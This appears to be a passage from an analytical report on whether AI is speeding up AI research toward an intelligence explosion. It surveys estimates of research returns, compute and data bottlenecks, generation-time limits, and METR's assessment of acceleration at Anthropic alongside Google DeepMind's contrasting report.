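For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for the average speed of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. The highest of these estimates, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. This estimate deserves little weight because it depends on efficiency having doubled every two years, which they inferred from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's abstract, which reported that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

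Eth and Davidson rely most on the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, because that field is the closest of these to today's leading AI. They also cite preliminary work by Epoch AI suggesting a ratio at least as high for language models. They conclude that the ratio is probably above 1, and they think these estimates understate the case because they leave out new abilities that don't come from efficiency. But they admit that the vision data measure the compute needed to train a system, while the paper-writing model depends on the compute needed to run one.

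Davidson and Houlden (2025) later estimated a slightly lower value for computer vision, 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their estimate adds little independent support because they and Forethought both drew heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates.

Most of these figures also rest on the questionable assumption that researchers produced all the progress. AI companies have been adding chips for experiments as well as staff. If the chips produced part of the progress, multiplying AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the past record suggests. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated a ratio of 1.9 for language models, but they estimate that accounting for compute cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1.

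Tadepalli comes closer to measuring the running costs that matter for AI labour. He relies mainly on the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combining this with three estimates based on training, he concluded that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows 2.4-fold, giving a ratio of 1.07. When he varied both figures within plausible ranges, the ratio exceeded 1 in 56% of his simulations. He treats a ratio above 1 as one of two conditions for acceleration, the other being that AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough.

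| Field | Source | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Learning to play games and similar tasks from limited experience | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
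| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Language models, before the allowance for compute | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly running costs | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only two of the eight ranges lie wholly above 1. One is for SAT solvers, and the other drops below 1 when compute is counted as an input. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they don't account for the possibility that the chosen measure of effort was wrong. Returns to software research clearly don't diminish as steeply as Bloom and his colleagues reported for the economy, but we can't tell from the evidence which side of the threshold they are on.

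### How much must each improvement in AI speed up research?

The returns ratio is enough to settle the matter only if AI does all the research, since 1% more efficiency then means 1% more labour. While people still do much of the work, a better AI might add much less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the feedback into three factors. Self-sustaining acceleration needs their product to exceed 1:

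$$\text{returns ratio} \times \frac{\%\text{ rise in research effort}}{\%\text{ rise in capability}} \times \frac{\%\text{ rise in capability}}{\%\text{ rise in efficiency}} > 1$$

In the fully automated Jones model, the last two factors multiply to 1, which leaves the condition that λ/β must be above 1.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many tests of AI systems. Each extra ECI point counts as a fixed percentage rise in capability. The paper takes the returns ratio to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. It estimates from the scores of past models that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points, so a 1% improvement adds 0.065 points.

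These two figures set the threshold for the remaining one. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.065 ECI points, that gain has to increase research effort by 1% to produce the next 1% improvement. This works out to about 15% more research effort per ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

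The actual gain so far seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% a point. An average of 15% would have required a roughly tenfold rise.

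At 9% a point, each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to only about 0.6% further improvement. That is well short of what self-sustaining acceleration requires, so progress would gradually slow if the numbers of people and chips stopped rising. If they kept rising, the feedback would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow more than twice as fast as it would without feedback.

An average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If Claude's whole fourfold boost to productivity had come in the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, and Anthropic would already have crossed the threshold.

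### Which of these numbers are guesses?

The 9% is the least reliable number because it rests on engineers' own impressions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% a point. The engineers were also describing their own work, which is only one input to research. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If labour also contributes a third of research effort, quadrupling labour would raise total effort by only 59%, or about 3% a point.

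Another way to estimate the gain is to count the extra copies of an AI that would be as useful as a better AI. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies. How much those copies help depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If the share is half, 10% more copies add about 5% to research effort. To reach the threshold of 15% per point, a company would need to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI if a point is worth 30% more copies, and roughly all of it if a point is worth 15% more. No company has published its share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

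The threshold could be wrong too. The assumption that efficiency triples every year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and other estimates range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for all methods combined. If tenfold is right and research effort still triples, the returns ratio is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the rough figure of 9%. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold instead, the threshold rises to about 18%. So the conclusion that AI falls short of self-sustaining acceleration depends on a growth rate that nobody has measured well.

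The growth of research effort is just as uncertain. Staff numbers at leading companies have risen two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has risen 3.3-fold, but the staff figures include people who do no research. If AI has recently made research effort grow much faster, as OpenAI's figures suggest, the returns to that effort may be lower than the model assumes.

The estimate of 4.5 points per doubling comes from models that used more compute, but the authors apply it to better algorithms. This would be safe if compute and algorithms were interchangeable, but many new methods help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they get ahead of the compute available for training. They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because developers with a growing supply of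 chips had good reason to look for methods that suited large runs, while an AI with a fixed supply would look for different ones.

The model also assumes that research by AI has the same returns as research by people, an assumption it needs in order to use historical data. An experiment at METR gives some reason to doubt this. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The returns to human labour on the same task fell much more slowly.

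Because so many of its inputs are weak, the calibration is more useful for working out what to measure than for deciding whether acceleration has begun. Whitfill and Cunningham, who helped produce it, call it "very loose" and consider the link from AI capability to the speed of algorithmic progress its most uncertain part.

Better data would still describe only the present, because any of the three factors can change as AI improves. If AI can improve only some of the procedures used to train a model, overall efficiency might accelerate at first, but the other procedures would soon limit it, like the part of Thorstad's program that can't be sped up. Measurements from the early stage might put the product above 1 shortly before progress stalled.

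## Could compute, human labour or time halt the feedback loop?

High returns keep a feedback loop going only while nothing else runs short. AIs might think of good ideas quickly but still have to wait for chips to test them, for people to do work that AI can't, or for a training run to finish.

AI labour might be plentiful. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that matches the best human researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems. They calculate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers, while leading developers employ thousands of people. How much this would speed up research depends on whether the extra labour could make up for a lack of extra compute.

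### Can AI labour replace compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, because compute can't do much of what researchers do, σ is 0.5. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, with a σ of 0.

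The usual formula combines research labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *K*, into research effort, *F*:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $F = K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The table shows the factor by which research effort would rise if AI labour grew while compute for experiments stayed fixed, with compute and labour weighted equally (γ = 0.5).

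| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |

If labour substitutes well for compute, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort thirtyfold. The extra researchers might design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early. If labour and compute are strong complements, the same increase doesn't quite double research effort, and adding still more labour achieves almost nothing.

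A low σ can therefore stop a loop even when returns are otherwise high. When λ was 0.6 and β was 0.5, each doubling of AI efficiency made progress 7% faster, but that calculation left out compute for experiments. With the same λ and β and a σ of 0.5, the first doubling of efficiency raises research effort by 33% instead of 100%, and progress slows by 16%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what acceleration would require if AI could do everything a human researcher does and the stock of chips stayed fixed:

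- If σ is above 1, the returns ratio, λ/β, must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the returns ratio multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1. With equal weights the ratio would have to be above 2, and the only field with an estimate that high is SAT solvers, where the data are poor.
- If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as technology advances. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers, so Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible.

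### How serious is the compute bottleneck?

In other industries, labour and capital are usually complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives economists' estimates that correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make it only about 2 to 100 times faster, depending on σ. An estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing implies a maximum speedup of five or six times.

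Forethought doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI could raise it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, while AI researchers would become cleverer and faster too. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies gradually reorganise their work around whatever is abundant. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise theirs in days or weeks.

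These are good reasons to distrust the figures. Forethought also argues that a limit below ten is implausible because superintelligent researchers could do so much with the chips they had. This argument is less convincing, since anyone who thinks large experiments are necessary will find a low limit plausible.

Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 yearly observations. They assumed that each company tried to get its research done as cheaply as possible, so they could estimate σ from how it responded to changing prices.

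Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. The companies increased their compute per employee so much that wages fell as a share of their costs, as one would expect if compute could replace labour. This method gives a σ of 2.58.

But an experiment on a small model may reveal little about what works in a much larger one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second method, in which progress depends on the number of experiments near the scale of a company's leading models. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them. This method gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a σ below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing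 without extra large experiments.

Both estimates have serious problems. If total research compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. And when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just below the threshold.

The estimate of −0.10 rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time. The very close fit to the data is unsurprising, because the method uses training compute to explain a figure calculated from training compute.

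History is also hard to reconcile with a σ near zero. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments those chips could run has fallen over the past decade. Progress did not slow, as it should have if it had depended on such experiments.

Researchers may have kept up the pace by learning more from small experiments. If results carry over from experiments a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, one such gain wouldn't remove the bottleneck, but AIs that kept learning from ever smaller experiments could loosen it. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but say it is unclear whether experiments need to grow with training runs. Chen and colleagues call the disagreement over this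 question the "empirical crux" of the debate about whether RSI is feasible.

Companies could gather better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Until someone does this, estimates of the bottleneck are largely guesses. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort sixfold if σ were 0.83 and tenfold if it were 1. For a 100,000-fold increase, the figures are 20-fold and 316-fold. On this view, limited compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop the later ones. Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within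 a year, without more hardware, at 10–40%.

### Training compute, chips and data

Compute could also run short in training, because many past improvements in method have helped mainly in very large runs. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of neural network with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depended on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the evidence for this bottleneck as shaky and suggests plausible ways for automated researchers to overcome it.

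In practice, the stock of chips is growing, and better AI can earn the money to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle produce acceleration by itself. But the loop depends on new data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also argues that the time needed to manufacture better chips will dampen the feedback, because nobody can shorten it arbitrarily.

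Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers already work around this in mathematics and coding through self-training. Self-training also suits AI research fairly well, because an AI can test a change and see whether it helps. In fields such as biology, feedback from the real world is slower, noisier and more expensive.

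Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

### What if AI can't do every research task?

The equations so far assume that AI can do all of a researcher's work. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do only some. In his model, AI progress helps research by raising "capability", the share of tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency", the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61, so the ones that AI can't do limit how much the others can speed up research.

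Better efficiency isn't enough on its own. If α is the share of tasks AI can do, then even unlimited AI labour can multiply the research done by people alone by at most:

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about 6. Even if people put all their time into the other half, they can't keep up. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370.

Better capability isn't enough on its own either. If AI learns to do more tasks but still needs as much compute for each one, the same chips have to be divided among more tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. However many tasks its AI can do, the company can never do more than twice the research its staff could do alone. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, because faster progress in one can't make up for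 slow progress in the other.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI capability is growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

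He then calculates the returns to research for capability and for efficiency, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. The efficiency figure is his estimate of the returns ratio. The capability figure is how many times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
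| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37%, only efficiency improved too slowly for one, in 7% only capability did, and in the remaining 7% both did. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs, so he warns against treating it as the probability of an explosion. The growth rate of efficiency matters most. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but they occurred in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

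The capability estimate looks comfortably high, but it depends on Tadepalli's questionable assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Choosing a research direction might take an expert an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a week of coding. Ord also points out that the time horizon could become infinite while AI still lacked abilities that METR's tasks don't measure, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

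The model leaves out compute for experiments, which may make an explosion look too easy. But it probably also makes one look too hard by understating the effect of research judgement. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count this only as more efficient labour on that task, although better choices might speed up everything else. The model also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it doesn't cover the case where AI takes over research completely.

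Even then, a huge AI workforce might be hard to use well. A factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but making the same discovery twice is nearly worthless. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that models of technological progress have left out the ability to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. The Jones equation allows for duplicated work through λ but treats λ as constant. If work became harder to divide as the number of AIs rose from thousands to millions, the equation would overstate their progress.

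### How quickly can each turn of the loop go?

Some steps take time however many researchers and chips are available. Chan and colleagues note that the training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, but nobody knows how much time these methods can save.

Ord shows that generation time, the time each turn of the loop takes, determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. Suppose every turn takes six months and squares an AI's capability score. A score of 10 becomes 100 after six months, 10,000 after a year and 100 million after 18 months. This growth is super-exponential, but the score never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

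Now suppose the first turn takes a year and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's calculation. Infinitely many turns would fit into two years, so the score would reach infinity by the end of the second year even if each turn added only one point.

Ord's general result sets two conditions. If $T_n$ is the time taken by turn *n* and $\Delta A_n$ is the capability it adds, growth is singular if and only if:

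$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \text{ is finite} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \text{ is infinite}$$

The turns must therefore shrink towards zero time fast enough for their total duration to stay finite. If successive turns took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their length would approach zero, but the total time would still grow without limit. Singular growth would then be impossible, no matter how much each turn added.

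Super-exponential growth always becomes singular in the Jones equation, which ignores generation time. In Ord's more realistic model, it doesn't have to and usually doesn't. He gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising this way for a year, the capability would increase about 310-fold, but it would never become infinite.

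Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing the next technology for printing chips may take decades, and better pretraining takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but that is such a small part of AI development that the gains would probably soon run out. If there is a shortest possible generation time, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

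0. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
1. AI does more and more of the work, which shortens each turn of the loop. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
2. Generation time reaches its minimum. If each turn still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
3. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

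A minimum generation time would rule out singular growth, but progress could still be fast. If each generation took a month and doubled capability, capability would increase 4,096-fold in a year. Ord adds that even an explosion in which AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year.

Current measurements may not show how far acceleration will go. A company in phase 1 might find that every improvement in its AI leads to a larger one, but it still wouldn't know how soon generation time would stop falling. Ord therefore treats such a finding as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests that regulators could require companies to report their generation times.

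### How could a growth spurt stall?

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at some parts of AI development than others. Progress could then come in spurts, each of which would look like self-sustaining acceleration for a while.

A spurt could end because AI improves only one component. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that procedure ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. The other procedure still uses 50 units, so the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. The feedback also weakens as the procedure improves. At first, a 1% improvement in the procedure makes the whole process about 0.5% more efficient, but after the tenfold gain, it adds only about 0.09%.

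A spurt can also end when the component itself nears a limit, as when low-level code already gets half of the performance its chips could deliver. AI could start a new spurt by improving a different component, but this may be difficult. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster. Testing a new design for the network itself takes much more.

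The gains could also stay in narrow skills. For the loop to continue, AI only has to get better at improving algorithms. AI research might accelerate, along with mathematics and other work that computers can easily check, while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy improves only slowly. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all skills. But the rest of the economy might still benefit soon. An AI trying only to raise its scores on research benchmarks could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with many other kinds of work.

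## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude's share of the company's new code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the codebase as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would without AI.

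AI also does well on some small research problems. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another test, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

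Anthropic's evidence about research judgement is weaker. The company found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of the previous November. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative, though it depends on one Claude model's ratings of other models.

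### Why does eight times the code bring much less than eight times the research?

Researchers do more than write code, and not all code is equally useful. Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research the extra code represents. Kwa is a researcher at METR, but the estimate is his personal view, and some of his colleagues dispute it.

Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work is 1. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). The answer is much the same if coding is a poor substitute for other work. In that case, an eightfold rise in code means that AI sped up coding by far more than eight times, because researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to other work.

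AI also tends to write longer programs. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although the margin of error was wide. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise is equivalent to only about a 4.4-fold rise in code written without AI.

Finally, research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which research speed is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. The table combines these figures.

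| What is measured | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code per person | 8 times |
| Code, allowing for longer programs | 4.4 times |
| A researcher's total output, if coding was half the job | 2.1 times |
| Speed of research, with no extra compute | 1.5 times |

The last figure could still be too high. Kwa's colleagues use AI to write a lot of code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. Researchers may also spend more time on coding than they should because AI has made it more fun. The figure could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

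People's reports of their own productivity have similar problems. In the early 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. That error may be smaller now that people have more practice with better tools, but gains in speed can also exceed gains in value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

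The difference arises partly because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems that, by the supervising engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of progress would be a mistake, because the company hadn't thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

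Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in its poll by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. Even so, the company expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean the company would do equally well if it lost all its AI but its technical staff got four hours of work done in every hour. The essay calls a gain that large very unlikely.

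### What did METR find at Anthropic?

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster, which was the main question in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, 2026), though AI companies give it free use of their models.

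METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured progress by scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it doesn't cover all the uncertainty. When METR analysed the scores in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the scores understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

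METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, progress without the extra help from AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks something other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it did so because the information could help other developers advance faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Readers can compare the 1.9 with the public scores of released models, but they have to take the 80% on trust. Even METR's researchers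 found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Two other details affect how far to trust the assessment. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

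*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent AI progress from accelerating further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR didn't find strongly diminishing returns either, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But AI still couldn't make very important contributions to the main parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR they saw only "signs of life".

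### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions:

- Overall progress in capabilities is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

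Anthropic's estimates approached this threshold during 2026. In April, it described its acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August, it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the August report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two. METR calculated from one of the company's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. By early November, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

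According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

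METR's margin of error is too wide to tell whether the true figure is above or below two. The answer matters for Anthropic's policy, but it is only weak evidence of whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because a doubling could happen just once.

### What else could explain the acceleration?

Reasoning models could also explain the timing. In 2024, developers began to release these models, which they train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index became about twice as fast around then, while Anthropic's didn't speed up that much until late 2025. Anthropic may have gotten the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

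This objection is serious because OpenAI's progress sped up and then held a roughly steady pace, even though the AI agents of 2024 were too weak to have contributed much. A lasting change of pace can therefore happen without AI doing the research. The objection could also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer, since the earlier period would then already include OpenAI's acceleration.

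METR roughly agrees about late 2025, but it believes that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so. Reasoning training can't explain all of the evidence, because OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text before any reasoning training, also shows much faster improvement since early 2026.

Anthropic's larger Mythos models are another possible cause. A large one-time gain from moving to a larger type of model would make a line drawn through the scores steeper, even if progress was no faster after the move than before. Mowshowitz says that one could have argued this from public models alone, but that the newer internal models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump alone didn't fit the data, but a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast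 as before fit quite well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

Compute for experiments may also have contributed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that isn't the same as research compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

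In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both research labour and compute for experiments makes software progress twice as fast, but doubling labour alone makes it only 46% faster. So if half of Anthropic's acceleration came from extra chips, its experience is much weaker evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. One could still say that AI caused the whole acceleration, because without AI Anthropic wouldn't have found so much compute worth buying.

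### Why did Google DeepMind report no speed-up?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but an internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. A recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

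The company also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work. This is weaker evidence than the steady index, because a change that needed five minutes of guidance counts the same as one that a programmer mostly wrote. AI could therefore save a lot of time without reducing the 88%. Engineers at Anthropic also direct and review much of the code that Claude writes.

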